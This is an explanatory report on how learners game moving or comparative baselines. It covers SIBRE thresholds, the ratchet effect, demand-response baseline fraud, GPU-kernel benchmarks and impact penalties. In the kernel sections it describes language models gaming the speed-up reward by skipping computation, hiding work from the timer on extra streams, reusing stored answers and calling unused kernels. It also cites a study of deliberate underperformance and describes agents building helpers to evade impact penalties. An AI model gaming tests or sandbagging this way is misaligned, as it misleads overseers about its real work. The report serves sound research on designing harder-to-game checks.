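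A moving baseline could cause a similar confusion. The threshold falls when the agent does badly and rises when it does well, so the agent can get similar rewards for very different results. SIBRE's proof avoids this by assuming that the value estimates settle before each threshold update, but in their experiments Nath and colleagues updated the threshold after every episode and report that this worked.

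Selection could favour low baselines more directly if a program chose learners by their improvement reward. Suppose two learners start with a SIBRE threshold of 10. One returns 10 in each of ten episodes and earns a reward of 0 in the last. The other returns 0 nine times, which lowers its threshold to 3.9, and then returns 10 and earns a reward of 6.1. If the program selected learners only by their last reward, it would copy the second learner because of its poor recent record, even if that learner hadn't failed on purpose. Selecting by raw return in the last episode would remove this advantage.

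The learners' capability also matters. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender in which recommendations changed users' interests and the mix of users who stayed. They ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners and selection every ten steps. Learners under selection shifted users more than equally accurate ordinary learners did when accuracy exceeded 60 percent, and less when it was lower. A test on weak learners could therefore miss an incentive that stronger ones would follow.

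Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, but this did not fully solve the problem even in the prisoner's dilemma. With ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The equivalent for a baseline would be to score each learner against a threshold built from another learner's results. Nobody appears to have tried this with thresholds like SIBRE's.

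*Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 study, trained language models to resist reinforcement learning by underperforming, but found that today's most capable models do not do this on their own.

### The ratchet effect

Economists worked out the incentive for agents who do look ahead long before machine learning researchers met it. Weitzman's model of the ratchet effect, which appeared in a journal in 1980, describes a factory manager who earns a bonus $b$ for each unit of output $y_t$ above a target $q_t$. The planner raises the next target by a share $\lambda$ of any excess:

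$$\text{bonus}_t = b\,(y_t - q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda\,(y_t - q_t)$$

(The full model also lets targets grow for other reasons, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the manager discounts future money at an interest rate $i$, the higher targets that follow an extra unit of output reduce its worth from $b$ to

$$b\,\frac{i}{i+\lambda}$$

If the interest rate is 5 percent and the planner adds 30 percent of any excess to the next target, the manager behaves as if the bonus were a seventh of its stated size. Rewriting the interest rate $i$ in terms of the discount factor $\gamma = 1/(1+i)$ gives exactly the formula for a reward measured against a running average. SIBRE's threshold follows the same rule as the planner's target, but the manager stays in the job as the targets move, while a learner trained one episode at a time does not take later episodes into account.

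As with the running average, the manager works less hard but has no reason to wreck the factory. The manager does have a reason if output in some periods sets the target without earning a bonus. Electricity companies have created payment schemes that work this way.

### Paying customers to use less electricity

In *demand response*, a utility pays customers to cut their consumption when power is scarce. Nobody can observe what a customer would have used otherwise, so the utility estimates it from recent use. This baseline is usually the customer's average use during the same hours over the last $N$ ordinary days. On an event day, when power is scarce, the utility pays a rate $r$ for each kilowatt-hour below the baseline. It pays only for cuts on event days and leaves those days out of later baselines.

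Take a household that normally uses 10 kilowatt-hours in the evening, under a ten-day baseline and a payment of $1 per kilowatt-hour. For ten ordinary days it uses 12 instead. At a price of $0.29 the extra 20 kilowatt-hours cost $5.80, and the baseline rises to 12. On each event day the household then uses its normal 10 and collects $2 for a reduction that never took place. After three events it has made a profit, and after five it is $4.20 ahead. In general, each extra kilowatt-hour on an ordinary day gains

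$$\frac{n\,r}{N} - p$$

where $p$ is the price of electricity and $n$ is the number of events whose baseline includes that day. The household gains when events are frequent or payments generous.

Wasting electricity is a nuisance for a person but easy for a battery. Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response*, simulated a year in a Honolulu home with solar panels, a 27 kilowatt-hour battery and a controller that minimised the household's costs. Each day the controller planned 35 days ahead, carried out the first day of the plan and then planned again. The scheme paid for the average reduction between 5 and 9 p.m. on event days:

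| Average evening load (kilowatts) | No scheme | $2 per kilowatt a month | $10 per kilowatt a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days that set the baseline | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Event days | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Apparent reduction | 0.0 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Share due to a higher baseline | – | 66% | 73% |

(A negative load means the home exported power.) At the lower payment, the home actually cut its evening load by about half a kilowatt on event days, but it also raised its load by a full kilowatt on ordinary evenings, and the utility paid for both. The exact shares depend on which battery schedule Ellman and Xiao chose for comparison, since several were equally cheap without the scheme. The monthly share at the lower payment also varied from 3 to 94 percent, depending on the weather and how often events occurred.

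*Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) describes the same manipulation but assumes that customers don't attempt it, since events are hard to forecast. The Honolulu simulation weakens that argument. The controller had only the probability of an event on each future day, and with up to 104 events a year, that was enough for the manipulation to work.

This controller was given the payment formula and solved for the cheapest plan rather than learning by trial and error. There is no known published example of a learned controller that found the trick. A reinforcement learner that ran a battery for months at a time, with the electricity bill as its reward, could plausibly find it. Some research on these schemes makes the utility the learner. In *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023), the utility learns customers' baselines as it goes and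 has to deal with their incentive to distort what it learns.

Overpayment alone doesn't prove manipulation. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) cites an earlier case study in which a utility paid out at least half its revenue in rebates solely because its baselines were inaccurate.

A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, faced an enforcement case over its baseline. The mill generated some of its own power and joined a scheme in which New England's grid operator paid participants to draw less power. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission alleged that the mill cut its own generation while the operator was setting its baseline, so that it drew unusually large amounts from the grid. The mill then offered reductions every day at the minimum price, which allegedly froze the inflated baseline and brought payments for reductions that never happened.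 According to the Sun Journal, the baseline period lasted five days and the mill took part for six months in 2007 and 2008.

The scheme would have been so profitable because the baseline was frozen. Under SIBRE, a threshold pushed down by one bad episode climbs back as the agent collects the extra reward, and the total gain never exceeds what the agent lost in that episode. A frozen baseline doesn't readjust, so five days of sacrifice can keep paying off for as long as the freeze lasts.

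FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) settled the matter with a civil penalty of $10 million, the return of $2,836,419 in profits and measures to ensure compliance. The company admitted the facts in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013), the company was bankrupt, so FERC's enforcement office accepted $3,036,419 in full settlement, only $200,000 more than the profits.

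Penalties after the fact leave the incentive in place for the next customer. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, propose changing the rule instead. Customers report their own baselines, and the organiser randomly selects only some of them to call on for each event. In schemes of this type, as Ellman and Xiao describe them, customers who were not called pay a penalty if their use differs from their report, so a customer who inflates the report could earn money if called but loses money otherwise. Muthirayan and colleagues prove that under their version, reporting truthfully is each customer's best choice whatever the others do.

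## Can a code-optimising model raise its speed-up score without faster code?

Yes, and it happens often in training. Language models rewarded for writing fast programs have learned to skip the computation, run it where the timer doesn't measure it, and reuse old answers. Nearly all of these tricks make the model's own program look faster. A model could also game the baseline by slowing the reference program, but published accounts of that are hard to find.

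### Reference time divided by candidate time

The programs in question are mostly kernels, small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Many projects use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task gives the model a working program in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and asks for a faster replacement. A test harness checks that the candidate's outputs match the reference's, then times both. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, reward the ratio

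$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{candidate}}}$$

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, add 0.3 for a correct output and give an incorrect one nothing.

Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the candidate takes 8, for a true score of 1.25. The candidate can raise its score while still taking 8 milliseconds. If its code makes the reference take 20 milliseconds, the score doubles to 2.5. If it instead hides most of its own work from the timer, so that only 0.5 milliseconds are recorded, the score is 20.

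To reach a score of 20 by slowing the reference, the candidate would have to make it take 160 milliseconds. Hiding work can raise the score far more, because the score grows without limit as the candidate's recorded time approaches zero. That may be one reason most known exploits lower the candidate's recorded time rather than raise the reference's, and another is that the model writes the candidate.

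Slowing the reference would still meet all three conditions for gaming a baseline. The reward depends on the reference time, and the same answer that slows the reference receives that reward, so training doesn't have to assign credit across episodes, as it would if the baseline were a running average.

### Programs that leave out the work

The crudest exploit is to return the reference code. Baronio and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter model often do this by copying the PyTorch code, wrapping it in error-handling statements or inheriting its method. A copy runs at the reference's speed and earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 under their rule, while a genuine kernel that runs half as fast as the reference earns only 0.8.

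Training strongly reinforces copies of the reference because, when a weak model can't write a correct kernel, they may be the only answers with any reward. If one answer in a group of sixteen is a copy and the rest fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the copy an advantage of 3.87. A kernel twice as fast as the reference would get the same advantage if it were the only answer to succeed. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

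*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits of this kind. A program may call the original operator, pass the operator's result through a kernel that changes nothing, or combine that result with values that have no effect. It may also run a kernel and ignore the output, put the kernel in a branch that never executes, or define a kernel and never call it.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show an answer that combines two tricks. Their models write in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels. The answer defined a Triton kernel, with the marker that declares it as one, but never called it. It also skipped the real computation in training mode, which is on by default in PyTorch, so the measured time left that computation out. An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to code without the marker, but its model could satisfy that rule with a kernel it never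 used. Liu, Xu and colleagues found such exploits in about 10 percent of the released model's answers to single-operation tasks.

To catch such exploits, their harness records which Triton kernels launch, times the program in both training and evaluation mode, and marks a candidate as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernels. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without this check, then applied the check to both when measuring results. The share of valid kernels at least as fast as the reference stopped rising after about 50 training steps in the run without the check, but kept rising in the run with it. At least in this pair of runs, then, learning to exploit the reward kept the model from getting better at writing fast kernels.

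Before reinforcement learning began, a 14-billion-parameter model already cheated in about 20 percent of its answers to tasks with several operations. After training with the check, that share fell to about 3 percent. Liu, Xu and colleagues give no matching figure for a run without the check, so part of the fall may come from the model getting better at writing real kernels.

The check counts launches but doesn't measure whether a kernel is useful. In one answer that passed, the model's kernel did a trivial summation that took 0.014 percent of the GPU time, while PyTorch did the rest of the work. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this *lazy optimisation*. They added a reward for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, and discarded most training examples in which that share was low. Together, the two changes substantially raised the share of kernels that beat the reference by at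 least 20 percent.

### How strict should the check be?

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks each answer in several layers. A rule-based program first looks for the Triton marker. A second layer checks whether the code actually calls the kernel and whether it relies on PyTorch, and a large language model judges whether the kernel performs the task. The code must then compile and match the reference on five test inputs. An answer that fails any layer receives no reward, however fast it runs.

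They also measured how many tasks each model appears to solve without the second layer. The figures give the percentage of tasks with at least one accepted answer in ten:

| Model | One operation, full check | One operation, second layer off | Several operations, full check | Several operations, second layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before kernel training | 23 | 25 | 0 | 56 |
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
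| TritonRL, started on DeepSeek-R1's examples | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| TritonRL, started on GPT-OSS's examples | 76 | 78 | 23 | 30 |

Woo and colleagues conclude that AutoTriton relied on shortcuts and that their own model learned to write genuine code. The single-operation columns support this. On tasks with several operations, however, the version of TritonRL that started on DeepSeek-R1's examples appears to solve 77 percent without the second layer but solves only 23 percent with it. Its reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks, so shortcuts may have survived on the longer tasks because training never penalised them there. Reward may not explain all of the shortcuts, since the first row shows that Qwen3-8B handed work back to PyTorch before any training on kernels.

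The two projects report very different results for AutoTriton. On tasks with several operations, Liu, Xu and colleagues count 30.6 percent of its answers as correct and at least as fast as the reference. Woo and colleagues accept a correct answer on only 1 percent of such tasks, even with ten tries. The gap is too large for different hardware to explain, and the likelier reason is that an answer with one trivial Triton kernel and a lot of PyTorch passes the first project's check and fails the second's. Published rates of cheating are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to detect it. Liu, Xu and colleagues consider language models too imprecise as judges and prefer evidence from execution.

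### Programs that only look fast

A GPU takes its work from queues called *streams*. KernelBench's original harness put a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. In *CUDA-L1*, the model learned to create extra streams and move the computation there. The main stream then emptied almost at once, so the GPU reached the end marker while the computation was still running. Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8 percent), and it produced an apparent 18-fold overall speed-up.

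They report two other exploits but not how often each occurred. The model sometimes reduced a task's size settings, such as the batch size, so that the program had less to compute. It also stored results by the input's memory address, so when new data arrived at an old address, the program returned the old answer. The harness allowed small differences between outputs, so these wrong answers occasionally passed.

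The instructions already forbade the model from using stored results or changing settings. Li and colleagues conclude that instructions alone can't close the timing loophole, and they changed the harness to wait for every stream to finish before recording the end marker. They also had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, inspect any answer whose reward jumped, giving it the three most similar known exploits as examples. It identified the exploits more than 60 percent of the time, so a model could still learn from the many it missed.

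In a different setting, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) tested an automated agent at NVIDIA on 235 kernel problems in *SOL-ExecBench* and flagged 14.5 percent of all its submissions for reward hacking. They had already dropped problems whose ambiguous definitions let the agent score a high speed-up without a faster kernel.

The cheating happened on a benchmark that compares a kernel with a calculated hardware limit and with a baseline fixed when the benchmark was released. This design stops a program from raising its score by slowing the reference, but it does not make the measurement of the kernel itself any harder to manipulate.

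### Has a model ever slowed the reference?

In the closest documented case, a program reuses the reference's memory but does not change the reference's running time. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes programs that compute nothing and still pass the correctness test. The harness runs the reference first, which leaves its output in memory. If the candidate's empty output then occupies the same memory, the harness reads the reference's answer there and credits it to the candidate.

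The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) guards against programs that reuse the reference's output, and invalidates any it catches. But two runs in the same process can share settings as well as memory, and a shared setting could affect the reference's speed. One of PyTorch's process-wide numerical settings allows matrix multiplication in TF32, a faster and less precise number format. If a candidate turned this setting off and the harness then timed the reference in the same process, the reference's matrix multiplications would use a slower format.

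A model could slow the reference this way, but that isn't evidence that one has. The exploits reported from training in *CUDA-L1*, *Kevin*, *Dr. Kernel* and *TritonRL* work on the candidate's side, and so do all six in the GPT-5 project. A slowed reference may be rare because hiding work is easier and earns more reward. It may also go unnoticed when a harness records only the ratio, which doesn't show which of the two times changed. Logging the reference time for every run would settle the matter with little effort. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds beside most candidates and 20 beside one of them, the difference needs an explanation.

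References are often slow even without tampering. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, and the reference carries out the full matrix multiplication although nearly all the terms are zero. CUDA-L1 replaced this with code that scales the rows, which ran 64 times faster. That speed-up is real and larger than the false 18-fold one, so the size of a speed-up alone doesn't show whether it is real.

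The choice of reference also affects a model's measured speed-up. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on tasks with several operations, first against ordinary PyTorch and then against the same code optimised by PyTorch's compiler. The share of its kernels that were correct and at least 20 percent faster than the reference fell from 25.6 percent to 1.9 percent, and GPT-5's share fell from 28.6 percent to 3.6 percent. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) makes a similar correction by allowing the reference to use TF32, so that a candidate can't score a speed-up merely by being less precise.

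### Separating the two measurements

The surest way to keep a candidate from slowing the reference is to time the reference first, in a separate process that ends before the candidate starts, and store the result.

A stored reference time goes out of date because GPUs run faster or slower with temperature and power, and no two are quite alike. If the reference took 10 milliseconds and the machine now needs 10 percent less time for everything, an exact copy of the reference finishes in 9 milliseconds and gets a speed-up score of 1.11. A model can't usually choose its machine, so this adds noise to the score rather than an incentive to game it. But a training run that rewards speed-ups of a few percent will often reward this noise instead of faster code.

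Li and colleagues run the reference and candidate in pairs on a dedicated GPU, in random order, for 30 minutes per candidate. They then split the measurements into seven groups, discard the evaluation if the groups differ too much, and use the median of the group averages. Because the runs are paired, drift affects both programs about equally and largely cancels out. However, unless each program has its own process, the reference runs again after the candidate has had a chance to interfere with it.

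A designer can get most of both benefits by running the reference in its own process, on the same GPU, just before and just after the candidate. Lin and colleagues reduce the remaining drift by fixing the GPU's clock speed and clearing its cache. Separate processes still share the hardware, so the harness also has to stop any work the candidate leaves running. Liu, Xu and colleagues start a fresh process for each evaluation, mainly to contain crashes. This prevents one candidate from changing settings for the next, but it protects the reference only if the reference runs in a different process from the candidate.

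### Fresh inputs

If each run uses new random inputs, stored answers will be wrong, and the harness can catch them by checking the outputs of the runs it times. Without that check, a program can compute properly during the correctness test and return old results during the timed runs. Li and colleagues test each program on 1,000 random inputs, after finding that the five used in earlier work were too few.

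Tests that draw random inputs from a single distribution can still miss errors. KernelBench v0.1 can draw from several distributions, including ones that produce only positive numbers or occasional extreme values, but it still uses the normal distribution by default.

Testing on fresh inputs doesn't expose a program that skips the work when the correct answer hardly depends on the input. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 KernelBench tasks with this or similar faults. One example is the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The mean is the same for every list of a given length, so a program can return that constant and always be correct without computing the softmax. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired many of the faulty tasks but kept some of the reductions METR had flagged, because real programs use them.

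### An honest clock

Synchronised timing, where the harness waits for all streams to finish before it stops the clock, closes the loophole that a third of CUDA-L1's early programs used. It doesn't help if the candidate can replace the function that reads the clock. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for another type of AI chip, therefore requires the evaluator to control the whole measurement path. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) places each kernel in a complete language-model serving system and measures its response times from a separate process. Hidden work then either adds to the response time or leaves the output wrong.

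Very short tasks raise a different problem because starting a kernel takes a small fixed time. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds, so this overhead could make up most of the measured time. The update enlarged these tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

The update also suggests a check that needs no reference program. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the 16-bit format used, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the arithmetic, so the minimum total time is still 0.138 milliseconds. Any measured time below that must come from a measurement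 error or a cheat.

The test catches only impossible timings. If a kernel really takes 1 millisecond, a false reading of 0.2 milliseconds would multiply its score by five and still pass. The lab advises people to inspect high-scoring programs by hand, because new exploits keep appearing after each repair.

### Capping the reward

Designers also cap the reward for a single speed-up. Liu, Xu and colleagues count speed-ups above 3 as 3, and Woo and colleagues set the cap at 2. With a cap of 3, a false speed-up of 18 earns no more than a real one of 3. A real speed-up of 64 also earns only 3, so the model gets no extra reward for improvements beyond the cap.

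How much a cap helps depends on what the learning rule does next. Take eight answers with honest speed-ups of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.5, plus a false 18. Under leave-one-out averaging, the false answer's advantage is 16.8 without a cap and 1.8 with a cap of 3. GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely undoes this:

| Answer | GRPO advantage, no cap | GRPO advantage, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
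| False 18 | 2.64 | 2.52 |
| Honest 1.5 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Honest 0.9 | −0.43 | −0.84 |

The cap restores the difference between good and bad honest kernels, which the false score had almost eliminated, but it barely reduces the incentive to cheat.

Li and colleagues limit rewards in another way, by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justify this limit by saying that a speed-up of 1.5 is already a significant achievement. But after normalisation, 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which may be a much larger or smaller speed-up.

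Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a moving limit that cuts off rewards more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the last 100. The limit is meant to remove abnormal timings, and it should work while those are rare. But it is calculated from the model's own recent rewards, so frequent false scores can raise it. If 33 of the last 100 rewards were a false 18 and the other 67 were an accurate 1.2, the mean would be 6.7 and the standard deviation 7.9. The limit would then be about 18.6, and every false score would pass unchanged.

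## Can an agent game a penalty that compares the world with what inaction would have left?

An agent can game this penalty if the imagined inaction starts from a situation the agent brought about. It cannot change how the world was at the start, or how the world would be if it had never acted. Agents measured against those baselines have still behaved badly in experiments, but only because they followed a poor standard. Many designers instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and the agent's earlier actions affect that baseline. There appears to be no published case of a trained agent exploiting this.

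### A price on change

A robot that earns reward for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase on the shortest path, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. No designer can list everything the robot might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put a general price on change instead. At each step the agent receives

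$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s$ is the actual state of the world, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If breaking a vase carries a penalty of 10 and a detour reduces the task reward by 2, the robot takes the detour. If making an omelette adds 50 to the task reward and breaking the eggs carries a penalty of 10, the robot still breaks the eggs.

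*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this kind of baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not performance. The baseline is still part of the reward, so an agent may gain reward by changing it.

To measure the difference, Krakovna and colleagues look at what the agent could still bring about. Let $R(x; y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't. (In a discounted version, $R$ is lower for states that take longer to reach.) *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states:

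$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

Two vases, each either whole or broken, have four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. If both vases are broken in the baseline world, the agent gets no penalty for breaking them.

### Three worlds to compare with

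Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step, and let $I^t(s)$ be the state after $t$ such steps.

| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s'_t = s_0$ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | $s'_t = I^t(s_0)$ | The world now, had the agent never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | $s'_t = I(s_{t-1})$ | The world now, had the agent skipped only its latest action |

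A causal diagram has a path from an early action through the baseline to a later penalty only when the baseline is stepwise. Only that baseline is computed from a state, $s_{t-1}$, that depends on the agent's earlier actions.

### Obeying a poor standard

When the starting-state baseline penalises an agent for other people's changes, the agent can avoid the penalty by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised. The agent can avoid this by taking the dish off the belt.

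The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It creates another problem, *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own success. Suppose a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the agent rescues the vase at step 3 of 20 and the penalty is 1 per step of deviation, leaving the vase safe adds another 17 in penalties. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the penalty ends as soon as the vase breaks, and the agent keeps the 50.

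In this case, the agent hacks the reward by changing the actual world to match the baseline. It hasn't gamed the baseline itself, which it can't influence. Protecting the baseline further would therefore not help, and the designer has to choose a different one.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in both situations, using *gridworlds*, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agents learned by Q-learning over 10,000 episodes, and their random exploration fell to zero over the first 9,000. A simulator worked out what inaction would have led to. For each penalty the researchers tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, judged by a score the agents never saw. On that score, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one. The results for discounted relative reachability, averaged over 20 runs, were:

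| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the dish) | Good |
| Inaction | Near-optimal | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Stepwise inaction | Near-optimal | Good |

A score of 0 means that none of the eight strengths prevented the bad behaviour. That makes sense for the vase, because once the agent has collected its 50, only the penalty affects its choices, however small it is. In both worlds, agents with the wrong penalty did far worse than agents with no penalty.

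Whether the agent offsets also depends on how the penalty measures differences from the baseline. When the researchers ignored delays and counted only losses, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty, since the agent could always put it back. The agent therefore had nothing to offset and left the vase off the belt. When they counted gains as well as losses, the agent offset again.

In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. The choice of baseline did not affect the result. Relative reachability worked, while a cruder measure failed because it gave every irreversible push the maximum penalty.

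The stepwise baseline did well in all of these worlds, but the agent had little to gain in any of them by shaping its own comparison state. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a learner would do that.

### Damage that arrives later

After the rescue, the vase is off the belt in both the actual world and the stepwise baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

An agent can game the penalty when its actions have delayed effects. Suppose a vase is in the agent's way, and the penalty is 10 for smashing it but 1 for setting it on a moving belt. If the agent sets it on the belt, the vase falls and breaks two steps later. By then it would break whether or not the agent acted, so the baseline world also has a broken vase and the break adds no penalty. The agent has got rid of the vase for a penalty of 1 instead of 10. This is true gaming because the agent's earlier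 action changed the baseline, so the damage went unpenalized.

*Inaction rollouts* are the usual repair. After each action, a simulator runs two futures forward, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either. For a simple measure the penalty becomes

$$(1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, d\left(I^k(s_t);\, I^k(s'_t)\right)$$

The vase breaks if the agent sets it on the belt and stays whole if the agent does nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives a penalty of about 9.8 as soon as it sets the vase on the belt, which equals a penalty of 10 discounted over two steps.

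Krakovna and colleagues summed over all future steps because an earlier version compared the two futures at a single step and missed any damage after it. If the comparison were made five steps ahead, an agent could escape the penalty by using a belt that takes six steps to cause damage.

### A driver who lets go of the wheel

Rollouts are calculated as if the agent does nothing after its current action, which can be very unrealistic. Doing nothing is harmless while a car is parked, but once an agent has driven it onto a winding road, the car will crash if the agent stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline world would spill the coffee anyway.

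With complete rollouts, an agent shouldn't set off just so that it can do damage later without a penalty, at least if losses simply add up. When it sets off, the rollouts compare a car that will crash if the agent then does nothing with one that stays parked. If the crash counts as 100 and the coffee makes up 5 of that, the agent has been penalized for the coffee before spilling it. If the rollouts stop after a few steps, before the first bend, the agent gets little penalty for setting off and still gets none for spilling the coffee. It could then gain by creating a situation in which inaction is disastrous. This follows from the arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tested it on a trained agent.

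Complete rollouts also have a drawback, because they penalize the agent for a crash it is going to prevent. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) compare this to letting an agent jump without letting it plan its landing. They suggest rollouts in which the agent keeps following its current policy.

They also argue that inaction is often an unsafe standard. If the agent took over from a human driver on a highway, the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted and the car crashed. A designer could use a better default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues expect it to be hard to define one that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that researchers have to solve before using such penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

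### A divisor that grows with the agent's options

A related penalty includes a normaliser that the agent can influence. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. With $Q_i(s, a)$ as the return the agent could get on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ as doing nothing, the penalty is

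$$\frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

assuming that the returns are positive. Turner found that agents trained this way kept their options open, both in gridworlds and in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die.

The divisor is larger in states where the agent could achieve more. An action that changes the total by 2 is penalized by 0.2 when the divisor is 10, but only by 0.05 when it is 40. Raising the divisor from 10 to 40 is itself penalized by at least 1.39 ($\ln 4$), even in very small steps. If that penalty is near its minimum and there is no discounting, the agent would have a lower total penalty after ten actions of that size than if it had left the divisor at 10. The penalty is meant to discourage gaining abilities, but over a long enough run, gaining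 them could reduce the total penalty. This follows from the formula, and Turner's agents are not known to have done it.

### When the agent ought to undo its work

A penalty should not prevent all offsetting. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the robot for the vase, say by 10, when it opens the door. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't remove that penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door even adds another penalty of 10, because the intact vase differs from the broken one that inaction would leave. Under the plain inaction baseline, the robot would close the door to end the penalty.

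*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a worse example. A car has accelerated towards a red light, and if the agent does nothing, it will keep rolling and hit a pedestrian. The baseline therefore includes the collision, so the agent has no incentive to brake.

Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, and leave alone those that were the point of it, such as the rescued vase. For tasks with a definite goal, they suggest using a causal diagram to identify all the effects of reaching the goal and preserving only those.

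Vika suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. If a rescued vase brings a reward of 2 per step and a penalty of 1, the agent does not undo the rescue. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also outweigh the harm done by whatever it is rewarded for maintaining. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that earns reward at every further step has a reason to resist being switched off.

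Another suggestion in that discussion is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the new baseline, but the agent can again influence the comparison. If the penalty for a broken vase is 1 per step, smashing it ten steps before the next reward adds a penalty of about 10. Smashing it just before the reward adds only about 1, because the new baseline then includes the broken vase. An agent with some use for breaking the vase would therefore wait until just before the reward.

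In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with inaction from the start of that period. The shopping robot would close the door because it opened the door recently. It would not try to reverse changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on. Damage that occurs after the period would still go unpenalized.

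### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong described a more radical way round the stepwise baseline in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The agent builds a second machine to do its work and then does nothing itself. From then on its latest action is always inaction, so

$$s_t = I(s_{t-1}) = s'_t$$

and, in a world without chance events, the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. The helper only has to make sure that the agent can go on doing nothing.

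As a result, the penalty can catch only the construction of the helper. One commenter replied that rollouts do catch this, because they compare a future with the helper to a future without it. A designer could choose a measure on which any helper makes a difference, for example by counting every state other than the one before the helper existed.

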